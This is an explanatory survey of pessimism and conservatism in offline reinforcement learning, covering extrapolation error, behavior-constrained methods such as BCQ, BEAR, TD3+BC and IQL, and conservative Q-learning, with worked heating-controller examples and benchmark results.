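# Pessimism and conservatism in offline reinforcement learning as a template for cautious agents

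## Learning to act from a fixed record

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions from a fixed record of earlier decisions and their results, without trying anything out while it learns. The record might hold the treatments that doctors chose for past patients, or the replies that staff gave to customers of a web shop. An older name for the same problem is batch reinforcement learning. The main difficulty is that the program tends to overrate actions that rarely appear in the record. Most of the field's methods respond by treating such actions as bad until evidence shows otherwise, which researchers call pessimism.

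### States, actions and values

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that acts) interacts with an environment that responds. For example, the agent might be a controller that runs the heating in a house. Every hour it reads the indoor temperature, the outdoor temperature and the clock, which make up the *state*, s. It then picks one of ten boiler settings, the *action*, a. Over the next hour it earns a *reward*, r, a number that rises with the occupants' comfort and falls as the gas bill rises, and the house passes into a new state, s′. A *policy*, π, is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state. The goal is to find the policy that collects the most reward over time. A *discount factor*, γ, a little below 1, makes a reward count slightly less for every hour of delay.

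Houses warm slowly, so the benefit of burning gas at five in the morning comes at seven. A controller that considered only the next hour's reward would never burn it. The central quantity of the field, the *action value* Q(s, a), therefore includes later rewards. It is the expected total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. A controller with the action values of the best policy could act perfectly by picking the setting with the highest Q in each state.

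The usual way to estimate Q is the Bellman update, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman. Each hour of experience gives one row of data, (s, a, r, s′), and the algorithm known as Q-learning uses the row to move its estimate of Q(s, a) toward a target:

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

The target is the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, according to the current estimates. So the value at five o'clock depends on the estimate for six, which depends on the estimate for seven. If a table holds the values and the controller keeps trying every setting in every state, the estimates converge to the true values. Realistic problems have far too many states for a table, so a neural network replaces it. The network returns a number for any pair of state and action, even if its training data contained no similar pair.

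### Taking away the trials

Now suppose the family won't let a learning program control the boiler, and instead gives it a logbook from last winter that records each hour's readings, the setting somebody chose, and what followed. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) introduce this problem to newcomers in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The algorithm must find the best policy it can from a static dataset, and it interacts with the real environment only after training is over. The policy that produced the dataset is called the *behavior policy*, π_b, which here is the family's habits.

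The *support* of the data in a given state is the set of actions that appear in the dataset often enough for a program to learn from them. If nobody in the house ever went above setting 6 on a freezing night, settings 7 to 10 are outside the support in those states, and a policy that picks one of them takes an *out-of-distribution* action.

There are good reasons to accept such a restriction. Levine and colleagues point out that clinicians would hesitate to let even a fully trained policy treat a patient, and would not let a half-trained one do so. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, add that an accurate simulator is hard to build when patients, students or users are part of the environment, so the program cannot make its early mistakes in simulation either. Logs of normal operation, however, already exist. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement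 Learning for Economics*, compares learning from them to working with observational data, where the analyst cannot change the choices that produced the log. The aim differs, though, because the offline learner must produce a rule for acting.

Even simply copying the family is harder than it looks. Levine and colleagues restate a 2011 result by Ross and colleagues about a program that learns from a record pairing every state with the best action. Suppose the program still errs with probability ε on states like those in the record. Over H steps, the best general bound on its expected number of mistakes grows with H²ε, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar states where the program makes more. If the program can visit those states during training and learn the best actions there too, the bound grows only with Hε. Ignoring constant factors, if ε is 0.001 and H is 100, the first bound is 10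 mistakes and the second is 0.1.

The program is meant to heat the house better than the family does, not to copy them, since they presumably do it badly. So it must do things they did not do, and it has to estimate the results of those actions from little or no data.

### How the error grows

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named the resulting failure *extrapolation error* in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. A learner makes this error when it assigns unrealistic values to state-action pairs that its data do not contain.

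Suppose the record shows that somebody chose setting 4 at five o'clock on a freezing morning. To update the value of that choice, the algorithm needs the maximum of Q over all ten settings at six o'clock. Four of those settings have never run on such a morning, so the network can only guess their values, and the maximum tends to select a guess that is too high. That error inflates the target for the recorded choice at five o'clock, and the next round of updates carries it back to four o'clock. If setting 10 were the overestimated one, an online controller would try it, overheat the house, receive a low reward and lower its estimate. The offline learner gets no such correction, so its errors accumulate over successive rounds of training.

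A small calculation shows how large the effect can be. Let the true value of all ten settings be 0 in every state, and let each estimate miss by an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. No single estimate is biased. But the largest of ten such errors averages about 1.54, so the maximum in the Bellman target sits at 1.54 when the truth is 0. With γ at 0.99, the state one step earlier inherits a bias of 1.52. Now let fresh errors of the same size enter at each backup, that is, at each round of updates. A bias of B becomes

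$$0.99 \times (B + 1.54)$$

after the next round. Starting from zero, it reaches about 15 after ten rounds and 97 after a hundred, and it settles where the formula returns B itself, at 0.99 × 1.54 / 0.01, or roughly 152. There is no reward anywhere in this example, and the estimates end up at 152.

In practice, a network tends to misjudge neighboring settings in the same direction, which lowers the expected maximum error, and a clearly inferior action needs a large error to be chosen. But a robot arm has far more than ten possible movements, and with a hundred independent candidates the expected maximum is already about 2.5 standard deviations. A learner that can explore also overestimates the action it rates highest, but it can correct the estimate by trying that action.

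Fujimoto and colleagues list three sources of such errors, the most obvious being missing data. A finite sample can also give the wrong probabilities for an action's outcomes, and a network fits best where its data are densest, which may not be in the situations the new policy leads to. Giving more weight to the relevant data helps only if the record contains them.

The failure can occur without neural networks or bad data. The paper's supplement gives an example with two states and two actions, in which action 1 earns a reward of 1 in state 0 and every other choice earns nothing. The dataset comes from the optimal policy and has one row for each state: action 1 in state 0, which leads to state 1, and action 0 in state 1, which leads back to state 0. The supplement applies kernel-based reinforcement learning, an older method that values an action by averaging over recorded uses of that action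 in similar states. Because the dataset has only one example of each action, the method gives action 1 the value 1/(1 − γ²) in both states and action 0 the value γ/(1 − γ²). At γ = 0.99, these values are 50.3 and 49.7, so the agent chooses action 1 everywhere, including in state 1, where it earns nothing.

### Two learners, one dataset

The main experiments in the same paper tested whether this happens to a standard algorithm on a task of moderate size. The task was Hopper-v1, in which a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward. The algorithm was DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which suits continuous actions. It trains one network to estimate Q and a second to output the action with the highest estimate, so the second network replaces the maximization over actions.

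In each of three setups, a DDPG agent learned from data that another DDPG agent gathered. In the "final buffer" setup, the acting agent trained for a million steps with heavy random noise in its actions to make the data varied, and a new agent then learned from all the stored data. In the "imitation" setup, an already trained expert generated a million steps of data. In the "concurrent" setup, two agents trained side by side for a million steps on the same growing store of data, but only one acted. Fujimoto and colleagues ran each setup with five random seeds and a discount factor of 0.99, and every 5,000 steps they measured the average reward over ten episodes without noise.

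The passive agent did far worse than the acting agent in all three setups. In the concurrent setup, this gap appeared in every trial. The passive agent's value estimates were unstable or diverged, while the acting agent's stayed steady. When trained on expert data, the passive agent quickly began taking actions the expert would not have taken, and it failed to learn the task at all.

The concurrent result is the most informative because it rules out poor data as an explanation. Both agents used the same algorithm and the same rows, but they had different starting weights and only one controlled the robot. When that agent overrated a movement, it made the movement, and the worse-than-expected outcome went into the store. The passive agent overrated other movements, and the store held no outcomes that could correct those estimates.

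This result comes from one algorithm on small simulated robots with a handful of seeds, so it cannot show how common the failure is. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) covers Atari video games, with data from a single behavior policy. The existing algorithms also performed worse there than both the policy that had produced their data and a standard Q-learning network that learned by playing the games.

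An uncorrected method can still succeed if the log is large enough and the task simple enough. In two toy problems, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, Fujimoto and colleagues found that plain DDPG learned well from just 5,000 steps of random movement, because random movement is enough to cover such small environments. Levine and colleagues cite a robot-grasping system that learned effective grasps by ordinary Q-learning from about 500,000 logged attempts, although further practice on the robot improved it considerably. So whether these methods fail depends on *coverage*, meaning how well the dataset represents the states and actions that the new policy would visit.

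### Optimism, pessimism and risk

Overestimates can even be useful to an agent that is free to explore. Under the long-standing principle of "optimism in the face of uncertainty", the agent rates each action by the best value it could plausibly have and picks the one with the highest rating. It then either gets a good reward or learns that its estimate was too high. A heating controller that is free to experiment for one winter should probably try setting 9 once.

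An offline agent cannot collect new data. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, explains that an online agent creates its own coverage, while an offline agent inherits whatever coverage the behavior policy left and has to guard against the gaps. The usual advice to be optimistic about uncertainty therefore becomes advice to be pessimistic. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, state the principle that an agent should choose the policy that does best in the worst world that the data leave plausible.

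Their argument rests on an asymmetry between two kinds of mistake. Let f be the true value of each option and f̂ the estimate, let x* be the truly best option, and let x̂* be the option with the highest estimate. The loss from trusting the estimate then obeys

$$f(x^*) - f(\hat{x}^*) \;\le\; \inf_x \big( [f(x^*) - f(x)] + [f(x) - \hat{f}(x)] \big) \;+\; \sup_x \big( \hat{f}(x) - f(x) \big)$$

The infimum is small as long as one good option exists that the estimate does not underrate by much. The supremum is the largest overestimate of any option, so it is small only if the estimate overrates none of them by much. A learner can therefore underrate nine settings out of ten and still choose well, provided the tenth is good and accurately estimated, but a single badly overrated setting can lead to a bad choice. Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. Buckman and colleagues expect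 it to matter in practice because most tasks allow many bad policies and few good ones, so a policy that ranks first because of an estimation error is probably bad. That seems right for a hopping robot, but less obviously right for a task where nearly any sensible behavior is acceptable.

Pessimism also has a drawback. If setting 8 before dawn is the best choice on freezing nights but the family never tried it, a pessimistic controller will not learn to use it.

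Pessimism differs from risk aversion, which is a dislike of gambles whose odds are *known*, though people easily confuse the two. Suppose a household compares electricity tariffs that can each save it between 0 and 100 euros a year. A fixed tariff saves 45 euros for certain. A variable tariff saves 0 or 100 euros with equal chance, and ten thousand past contracts confirm those odds. A new tariff has only two past contracts, and each saved 60 euros.

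A risk-averse household rejects the variable tariff, which is worth 50 on average, and takes the certain 45. If it takes the two new contracts at face value, it likes the new tariff even better, since both were worth 60 and so show no spread. A household that is pessimistic but indifferent to risk ranks the tariffs by a *lower confidence bound*, which is an estimate minus a margin of error. Two standard errors is a reasonable margin. The bound for the variable tariff is about 49, so the household prefers it to the certain 45. For the new tariff, two contracts could leave a standard error as large as 35, which would put the bound below zero, so the household rejects it. Ten thousand more contracts averaging 60 would raise the bound to 59, and the household would then choose the new tariff. The risk-averse household would still reject the variable tariff however much data it had about it. Pessimism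 is a response to *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from a lack of data, so it fades as data accumulate.

Researchers have applied this principle by restricting the policy to recorded actions, lowering the estimated values of unfamiliar ones, and subtracting a penalty for estimated uncertainty. These methods look like a template for cautious agents in general, because an agent rates an action lower the less it knows about it, and nobody has to list the dangers in advance. It is unclear whether the template transfers to language-model assistants and to agents that plan in an open-ended world, where the reward is itself a guess and conditions may have changed since the data was recorded.

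## Behavior constraints that keep to actions in the data

The most direct defense against overrated actions is to keep the policy from choosing them. The network's guess about setting 9 on a freezing night does no harm so long as neither the policy nor the maximum in the Bellman target can select it. With a table of values, this takes one change to Q-learning. Fujimoto and colleagues limit the maximum to actions that the dataset D records in the next state:

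$$r + \gamma \max_{a' \,:\, (s',a') \in D} Q(s', a')$$

In the two-state example, where the record holds a single action for each state, this rule leaves only the optimal policy. More generally, in worlds where every action has one fixed outcome, the restricted update provably converges to the best policy that uses only recorded actions, provided each state that the record reaches also has a row of its own. From any recorded state, this policy does at least as well as π_b. The guarantee doesn't extend to worlds with random outcomes, because probabilities estimated from a few rows can be wrong.

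### Candidates from a generative model

A robot's sensors almost never return exactly the same state twice, so a practical method can't require that an action was recorded in exactly the current state. The same paper's BCQ (batch-constrained deep Q-learning) fits a generative model to the dataset. Given a state, the model outputs actions that π_b might plausibly have taken there. BCQ draws n candidates, uses a second network to adjust each by at most Φ to raise its value, and takes the one with the highest Q.

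The number of candidate actions and the size of the allowed adjustment control how far BCQ moves away from imitation. With one candidate and no adjustment, it copies π_b. As the number of candidates grows and the adjustment range widens to cover all actions, it approaches ordinary Q-learning, with the same extrapolation error. BCQ also trains two Q-networks and gives more weight to the lower estimate in its target, which penalizes states where a lack of data makes the estimates differ.

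Fujimoto and colleagues ran BCQ on the three setups in which DDPG had failed. They added a fourth, with 100,000 steps from an expert that took random actions 30 percent of the time and added noise to the rest. BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the data-gathering policy every time. On clean expert data, though, it did worse than *behavior cloning*, which simply trains a network to imitate the recorded actions.

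### Support or frequencies

A model of the data seldom produces rare actions, which is a problem if the best action is rare. Suppose the log covers 1,000 hours in one freezing-night state. The family chose setting 3, with a true value of 4, in 980 of those hours and setting 6, with a true value of 10, in the other 20. The average value of the family's choices is 4.12. If BCQ draws ten candidates from a faithful model and adjusts none of them, setting 6 is among the ten only 18 percent of the time.

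Methods that match the *distribution* of the data have the same problem. They often cap the policy's KL divergence from π_b. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and developers also use it to keep a language model near its starting point. Choosing setting 6 every time would give a divergence of 3.9. Under a cap of 0.1, the policy can choose it about 11 percent of the time, and the average value rises only slightly, to 4.65.

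Matching the *support* is a looser constraint. The policy may give an action any probability, as long as π_b chose that action with probability at least ε. With ε at 1 percent, the policy can pick setting 6 every time and collect 10. With ε at 5 percent, setting 6 is ruled out and the policy can collect at most 4.

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, argue for support matching with a bound on the final loss, the expected gap between the learned policy's value and the best possible value. Let Π be the set of allowed policies. After many updates,

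$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, C(\Pi)\, \bar\delta \;+\; \frac{\ell(\Pi)}{1-\gamma}$$

Here δ̄ is the error that remains after each round of updates, averaged over the states in the data, for the allowed policy that makes it largest. C(Π) measures how far allowed policies can stray from the data. It equals 1 if π_b is the only allowed policy, and it can be infinite. ℓ(Π) is the largest loss the restriction can cause in a single update. A wider Π lowers ℓ and raises C, so ε sets the balance between the two. At γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies C·δ̄ by 9,900 and ℓ by 100, which makes it useless for predicting an actual score, but it does explain why loosening the restriction slightly can do a lot of harm when the value estimates are poor.

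BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction) has to keep the policy to actions in the data without knowing π_b, the policy that generated the data. It compares a few actions sampled from the learned policy with a few from the data, using the maximum mean discrepancy. With only four or five samples on each side, this statistic depends mostly on whether the policy's actions fall where the data's actions fall, and hardly on how often they do.

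The most realistic test used a million steps from a half-trained policy on simulated robots, with five seeds. BEAR beat both BCQ and an unconstrained learner by large margins. BCQ's scores tracked those of behavior cloning, which suggests that it was mostly imitating. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the support measure with a KL constraint, results on this data got worse, even after hand-tuning. On data from a random policy, the unconstrained learner often did well, because every action is inside the support of that data. BEAR's performance sometimes decayed in long training runs.

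Support matching treats the estimates for all actions above its threshold as equally reliable, a drawback the boiler example doesn't show. If returns have a standard deviation of 5, the estimate for setting 6, which rests on 20 rows, has a standard error of 1.1, compared with 0.16 for setting 3. If there were twenty equally good actions with 20 rows each, the highest of their estimates would exceed the true value by about 2 on average, so some of the optimizer's curse remains even among supported actions.

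### A penalty for distance

By 2021 these methods had collected generative models, extra networks and a good deal of tuning. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much of that was necessary. They started from TD3, a steadier successor of DDPG, and added one term to the objective that trains the policy:

$$\pi = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\lambda\, Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2\big]$$

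TD3+BC adds behavior cloning (BC) to the TD3 algorithm by training the policy on an objective with two terms. The first rewards high estimated value, and the second penalizes squared distance from the recorded action. The only other change is to rescale the state variables. The value term is multiplied by λ = α / mean|Q|, with α = 2.5. Without the division by mean|Q|, doubling every reward would double the value term relative to the penalty.

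Setting the derivative to zero in a single state gives the policy's action as the average recorded action plus (λ/2) times the slope of Q. If actions run from −1 to 1, the average |Q| is 100, and Q rises by 20 per unit of action, the policy's action moves away from the recorded average by 0.1 when α = 1, 0.25 when α = 2.5, and 0.4 when α = 4. In the experiments, performance hardly changed between α = 2 and α = 3, but it began to fall on some tasks at α = 1 and α = 4.

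The method's weakness is that the average may not be an action in the data. If half the family sets the boiler to 2 and the other half to 8, the penalty is smallest at 5, which nobody chose.

Fujimoto and Gu tested TD3+BC on D4RL, a collection of logged datasets that was then the standard benchmark. On its scale, a random policy gets 0 and an expert about 100. Over fifteen datasets of simulated robots that run, hop or walk, TD3+BC averaged 65 and behavior cloning 40. CQL, a method that pushes down the estimated values of unfamiliar actions, averaged 51 and took more than four hours to train, compared with 39 minutes for TD3+BC. These scores are from 2021 and should not be read as current standings.

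### Implicit Q-learning

BCQ, BEAR and TD3+BC still evaluate Q at actions that the learned policy proposes, some of which lie slightly outside the data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduces IQL, a method that never computes the value of an unrecorded action during training.

One easy way to achieve that is to use the action that the family actually took next, a′, in the target r + γQ(s′, a′). But this learns the value of the family's own habits, averaged over whatever they happened to do. Improvement requires the value of the *best* recorded action in s′, and in a continuous world each state usually has just one. IQL estimates it by regression with a lopsided loss. For an error u and a setting τ between 0 and 1, the *expectile loss* is

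$$L_\tau(u) = |\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)|\; u^2$$

The loss weights each squared error by τ if the estimate is too low and by 1 − τ if it is too high. At τ = 0.5 this is ordinary squared error, and its minimizer is the mean. At τ = 0.9, an underestimate is weighted nine times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size, so the minimizer moves toward the top of the distribution. As τ approaches 1, the minimizer approaches the maximum.

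IQL trains two functions with this tool. V(s) is the value of a state, and Q(s, a) is the value of an action as before:

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[L_\tau\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)\big], \qquad L_Q = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim D}\big[\big(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\big)^2\big]$$

Both averages use only recorded pairs, and neither includes a policy. The network for V can estimate a maximum from one action per state because it generalizes across similar states.

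IQL fits Q with the ordinary squared loss, which averages over chance outcomes such as the weather, and uses the expectile only across actions. Applying the lopsided loss directly to the target r + γQ(s′, a′) would be simpler, but it would overvalue actions that happened to be followed by good luck. If setting 2 usually leaves the house cold but the sun warmed it one morning, an upper expectile over outcomes would rate setting 2 too highly because of that morning.

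Kostrikov and colleagues prove that V never exceeds the value of the best policy restricted to recorded actions, and that it converges to that value as τ goes to 1. In practice they used lower values of τ, 0.7 for locomotion and 0.9 for mazes, because a higher τ makes the optimization harder. Rawat describes 0.7 as balancing exploitation of the best observed actions against the noise in finite samples.

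The log with the rare good setting shows how much this compromise gives away. With 98 percent of the actions worth 4 and 2 percent worth 10, solving for the expectile gives these values of V:

| τ | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 4.12 | 4.27 | 4.93 | 8.01 | 9.72 |

So IQL avoids unseen actions completely, but at the usual settings its values still depend heavily on frequencies.

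Q and V don't yet say how to act. For that, IQL imitates the data with weights. It trains the policy to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\exp\big(\eta\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))\big)\, \log \pi(a|s)\big]$$

Training gives more weight to recorded actions whose value exceeds the state's value, and less to the others. With η = 0 this is plain behavior cloning. The paper caps each weight at 100. In the boiler example with τ = 0.9, a policy flexible enough to fit the weighted data picks setting 6 about 97 percent of the time at η = 3, which the paper used for locomotion. At η = 0.5, which it used for robot hands and a simulated kitchen, the policy picks setting 6 about 29 percent of the time. The extraction step can therefore recover the rare action, but the value passed back to earlier hours is still 4.93 instead of 10, so the learner underrates whatever leads to this state.

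An experiment in a small maze shows why passing values back over many steps matters. The dataset held one optimal run and 99 runs of random movement. A method that estimated the values of π_b and then improved the policy only once gave values that fell to near zero a short distance from the goal, because most runs through those cells had not reached it. IQL with τ = 0.95 came close to the true optimal values.

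### When offline learning beats copying

If a method can't beat behavior cloning on the same data, its value estimates add nothing useful. The D4RL results in the IQL paper show when they help. On nine locomotion datasets, plain cloning totaled 467 points, TD3+BC 677, IQL 692 and CQL 699, but cloning only the best tenth of the runs reached 666. On six maze tasks in which a four-legged robot had to find a goal, the same filtered cloning scored 134, TD3+BC 164 and IQL 378. The locomotion data contain many near-optimal runs, so copying them is enough. The data for the larger mazes contain few or none, so the learner has to join good parts of different runs.

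Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, studied this question with theory and experiments on robot manipulation, mazes and Atari games. They found that offline reinforcement learning can outperform behavioral cloning by a wide margin when rewards are sparse or the data is noisy. An offline learning policy trained on sufficiently noisy, mediocre data can even beat one cloned from an expert, especially on long tasks. This makes sense because noisy data shows the consequences of mistakes and how to recover from them, which expert data may not.

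Most current comparisons use OGBench, which Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *OGBench*, built for agents that must reach specified goals. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) describes the version that has become usual for ordinary reward-seeking methods, with ten environments and five tasks in each. *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives scores for two of its ant mazes. Averaged over the five tasks in each, they are:

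| Method | antmaze-large | antmaze-giant |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 11 | 0 |
| IQL | 53 | 4 |
| FQL | 79 | 9 |
| ReBRAC | 81 | 26 |
| ALBUM (the paper's own method) | 90 | 28 |

ReBRAC is a tuned descendant of TD3+BC. FQL uses a flow model, which turns random noise into actions and can therefore represent two separate clusters, such as settings 2 and 8, without averaging them. In October 2026, *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* reported five scores averaging 95 for its own flow-based method on antmaze-large, the easier maze, which is now nearly solved, unlike the giant maze.

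The simplest family has the highest average. *ReBRAC-v2* (2026) reports an average of 74.8 over the ten standard environments, compared with 52.3 for the next best method. But on Cube Double, where a robot arm moves two blocks, it scores 8.3 and another method scores 40.1. On four of those block tasks, *Retimed Bellman Flows* (2026) reports scores of 27, 1, 0 and 0 for IQL and 97, 82, 93 and 25 for its own method, although it used the best checkpoint of each run.

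All of these papers rank their own method first, and several copy the baseline scores from one earlier paper, so agreement between the tables is weak confirmation. Tuning is a deeper problem, because researchers usually choose the settings that decide how closely a policy keeps to the data (Φ, ε, α, τ) by running trained policies in the simulator. *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, picks its settings on one task in each environment and reuses them for the rest. Fujimoto and Gu object that this defeats the purpose, since a real offline learner has no simulator to try them in. In a hospital, somebody would have to choose the degree of caution from the log alone.

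Imitation can also outperform methods that learn a value function. On a large maze with a point-shaped robot, *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports scores of 25 for ordinary cloning, 34 for IQL and 71 for a method labeled FBC, presumably cloning with a flow model. A more expressive policy improved the score there more than any value function in the comparison did.

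That fits an argument from two years earlier. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) tested the common belief that the field most needs better value estimates, and concluded that two other steps often limit performance more: turning the value function into a policy, and getting that policy to behave sensibly in states it first meets at test time. It recommends an objective like TD3+BC's over weighted imitation, which can only raise or lower the share of recorded actions. The TD3+BC objective instead follows the slope of Q to better actions nearby. ReBRAC's lead over IQL in the mazes is consistent with this recommendation, but the two methods also learn values differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the policy objective.

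### Poor data and unseen states

These constraints limit how good the policy can become. It can still do better than the family's average, and even better than their best night, because the learner can combine Monday's evening with Thursday's morning. But it can't use an action that nobody in the house ever tried. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) reviews the assumptions under which theorists can prove that a learner finds the best policy. The weakest of them still requires the data to cover every state and action that some optimal policy would visit.

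Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a state missing from the dataset has an empty support, so a behavior constraint has no recorded actions there to keep the policy close to. TD3+BC computes its penalty only at recorded states. BCQ's generative model outputs candidate actions in any state, but in a new one they are extrapolations. The policy then takes whatever action its network happens to produce, and it will encounter more such states if the world has changed since the data were collected.

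Fujimoto and Gu found a symptom of this in trained policies. They ran each policy for ten episodes and compared its worst episode with its average. Policies trained online were consistent, but every offline method they tested had episodes far below its average. This included their own method, TD3+BC, even though it always picks the same action in the same state. A benchmark that reports only average scores would not show the problem. They suspect that small deviations carry the robot into states where it never trained, as happens with imitation, but they did not isolate the cause.

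One aim of BCQ was to "lead to states where familiar data can be observed", and Kumar and colleagues suggested constraining the states a policy visits instead of the actions it takes, but left that to future work. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* recommends collecting data as diverse as possible and training policies that generalize to new states, which is nearly the opposite of more caution.

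## Conservative value estimates for unfamiliar actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the estimated values of unfamiliar actions instead of restricting which actions the policy can choose, as a behavior constraint does. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) adds CQL to existing algorithms with about twenty lines of code.

### The loss, worked through for one state

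CQL trains Q to minimize

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big] \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\log\sum_{b}\exp Q(s,b) \;-\; Q(s,a)\Big]$$

where y is the Bellman target. The first term is the ordinary Bellman loss, the squared gap between the estimate for a recorded action and its target. The log-sum-exp in the second term is what Rawat calls a soft maximum over all actions. With ten boiler settings it lies at most 2.3 above the highest estimate, so minimizing it mainly lowers the actions that the network rates highest, recorded or not. The final −Q(s, a) raises the recorded action at the same time. The weight α sets how strongly both effects count against the Bellman loss. (In TD3+BC a larger α let the policy move further from the data. In CQL a larger α holds it closer.)

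Take a freezing night and a boiler with only two settings. The family used setting 3, which the network values at 4. Nobody ever used setting 9, which the network values at 6. Leave out the Bellman term and let α and the step size both be 1. One step of gradient descent then lowers each action by its share of the soft maximum, exp Q divided by the sum of exp Q over both actions, and raises the recorded action by 1. The shares are 0.12 and 0.88:

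| | Setting 3 (recorded) | Setting 9 (never used) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 6 |
| After one step | 4 − 0.12 + 1 = 4.88 | 6 − 0.88 = 5.12 |
| After two steps | 5.44 | 4.56 |

After two steps the order has flipped, although nobody has learned anything about setting 9.

Without the Bellman term, the gap would keep widening, but in smaller and smaller steps. The push weakens as the estimate drops, because a low-rated action has almost no share in the soft maximum. In actual training, the Bellman loss pulls setting 3 back toward its target. Setting 9 has no recorded row, so in a table nothing would stop its slow fall. In a network, both actions share weights, which ties their values together. *Offline reinforcement learning: how conservative algorithms can enable new applications* (Kumar and Singh, 2021) describes an advantage over behavior constraints, which is that an unseen action does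 not need to be forbidden if its estimate is already low.

### What the theorems bound

Kumar and colleagues prove that if the loss omits the term that raises the values of recorded actions, and α is large enough, the estimated value of every action in the recorded states is at or below its true value. That version underestimates far more than necessary. Restoring the term removes the guarantee for single actions, because the estimate for a recorded action can now be too high, as in setting 3 of the table. The remaining guarantee is that, in each recorded state, the average of Q over the actions the policy takes does not exceed the policy's true value.

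The theorem covers a version of CQL in which the policy's own average of Q replaces the soft maximum. In a table, each update then sets

$$Q(s,a) = y - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_b(a|s)} - 1\right)$$

An action loses value if the policy takes it more often than the family did, and gains value if the policy takes it less often. Averaged over the policy's own choices, the loss is α times

$$d(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_b(a|s)} - 1\right)$$

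which is zero if the policy equals π_b and positive otherwise. In the earlier log, where setting 6 was the rare good choice with 2 percent of the hours, d is 0.02 for a policy that always picks setting 3 and 49 for one that always picks setting 6.

The proof assumes that π_b gives every action some probability in every recorded state. This strictly excludes setting 9, although a zero in the denominator would only push its value lower. The bound holds with high probability, and only if α is large enough to outweigh the sampling error. The required α shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of rows per state, so a hundred times as much data allows a tenth of the α. Another theorem, for a policy that changes while Q is still being learned, requires the policy to change slowly, so Kumar and colleagues set the policy's learning rate to a tenth of the Q-network's. They extend the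 main bound to linear functions and to a special case of neural networks, but not to deep networks in general.

"Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning" compares predicted returns with the returns policies actually earned on three datasets of a hopping robot. CQL's predictions were too low by 43, 11 and 7 points. The version that puts a lower bound on the value of every action was too low by 151, 23 and 157 points, while BEAR's predictions were too high by 66, 1,399 and 4. Taking the lowest estimate from twenty Q-networks, a common guard against overestimation, still overestimated returns by thousands of points or more.

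CQL's penalty is not quite pessimism in the strict sense, because it doesn't shrink on its own as data accumulate. It depends on an action's frequency in the dataset, not its count. An action with 20 rows out of 1,000 gets exactly the same penalty as one with 20,000 rows out of a million, unless somebody lowers α as the data grow. Kumar and colleagues sketch a variant that divides the penalty by the count, so that it shrinks with more evidence, but their experiments use the plain form.

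### The experiments of 2020

On D4RL, Kumar and colleagues compared CQL with behavior cloning, BEAR, two versions of BRAC (which penalizes a policy for diverging from π_b) and SAC, an online algorithm that they trained on the fixed data. They averaged over four seeds. Some of the scores:

| Dataset | Cloning | Best other baseline | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot, half-trained policy | 6.6 | 81.3 | 79.2 |
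| Hopping robot, half-trained policy | 29.0 | 47.6 | 58.0 |
| Hopping robot, random and expert data mixed | 10.1 | 11.1 | 110.5 |
| Medium ant maze ("play" data) | 0 | 0 | 61.2 |
| Large ant maze ("play" data) | 0 | 0 | 15.8 |
| Robot in a kitchen, partial demonstrations | 33.8 | 13.1 | 49.8 |
| Robot hand with a pen, cloned demonstrations | 56.9 | 26.5 | 39.2 |

CQL performed about as well as the best earlier method on data from a single policy. It did much better than earlier methods on data that mixed good and bad behavior, and in the harder mazes. Behavioral cloning still outperformed it on the pen task with cloned data.

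The baseline scores need some care, because Kumar and colleagues took those for the running and hopping robots from the benchmark's own paper. For two different datasets of the walking robot, all five baseline scores are the same to the decimal, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error. CQL's own score depends on the implementation too. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) raised its total over the locomotion datasets from 698.5 to 731.9 with a different activation function, a lower policy learning rate and 50 sampled actions in place of 10 for the log-sum-exp. (With continuous actions, CQL can only estimate that sum from samples.)

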